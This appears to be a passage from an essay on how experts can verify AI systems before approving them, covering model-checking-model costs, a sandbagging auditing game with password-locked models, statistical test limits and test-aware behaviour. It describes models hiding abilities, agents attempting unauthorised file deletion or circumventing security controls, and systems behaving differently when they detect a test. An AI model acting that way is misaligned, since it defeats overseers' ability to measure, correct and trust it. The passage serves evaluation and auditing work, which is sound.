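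Having a second AI do the checking saves less work than it seems to, because people still have to measure its errors. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings in which one model checked another's answers to these questions. Even under favourable assumptions, only six pairings needed fewer human checks than a simple random sample. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human checks as random sampling.

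### Applying the tests to AI sign-off

The sandbagging game, in which auditors try to identify models that are hiding their abilities, is a good starting point for testing the experts who sign off on AI systems. Taylor and colleagues could be sure which models were hiding their abilities because those models performed at least 10 percentage points better on some task when given a password. Under the rules, which a referee enforced, the honest models had to perform nearly as well as the models they came from, but they could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might lead auditors to accuse them falsely.

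The main limitation was the number of models. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those in the practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often such auditors would succeed. The first phase of the main game took 32 person-hours per model, so at that rate 20 models would take 640 person-hours and 100 would take 3,200. Twenty models that the same people trained in the same way might also provide much less evidence than 20 independent cases.

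Experts could build a record with less effort by predicting how a system will behave after release. Before approving a coding agent, for example, they could give a range for how many of 10,000 randomly chosen sessions in its first month will include an attempt to delete files without permission. Ten such predictions for each of four releases would give 40 results. These results would not be fully independent, since one mistaken belief about a model could make several predictions wrong.

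The company can also test the system directly. If a system has a probability p of failing each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A system that fails more than 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 representative tests in a row. Passing all 300 therefore puts an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. An expert who concludes from those tests that the system fails less than once in 10,000 uses is relying on something else, and should say what it is.

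### Where these tests can mislead

All of these calculations assume that the test cases resemble real ones. Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests, which puts an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate, but 5% of real requests are of kinds the tests don't cover. The system could fail on all of those, so the overall limit is about 5.1%, and more tests of the same kind would hardly lower it. Auditors' scores have a similar weakness, because an auditor who can recognise deliberately trained sandbagging may not recognise a problem that arose by accident. Drawing cases from real use helps, but a new model may attract new uses.

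Simple testing can't measure the risk of rare, severe harms. Showing that a system causes a disaster less than once in 10 million uses would take about 30 million representative tests without a failure, and a test that caused harm might itself be unacceptable. Scoring predictions after release won't work either, because there will be too few disasters. Experts can predict more frequent warning signs, such as attempts to get around security controls, but an expert who is well calibrated about those may still misjudge how often they lead to disaster.

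Auditors can also learn the test. If an auditor who is normally right 70% of the time recognises 10 of the 20 known cases from an earlier round and gets them all right, the chance of making five or more mistakes falls from 76% to 15%, so the auditor will probably pass. A different group should therefore make new cases for each round and vary the share that are faulty. Detailed feedback helps auditors learn but also reveals how the test works. One solution is to use some cases for training, with full answers, and keep others only for scoring.

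The hardest problem is a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The 3/n limit then applies only to its behaviour during tests, however many it passes. Test models that change their behaviour when given a password let researchers measure how often auditors notice a difference between tested and untested behaviour. Checking random samples of real use can also help, since the system is less likely to treat an ordinary request as a test. But a system that misbehaves only in rare situations could behave well in every session anyone checks.
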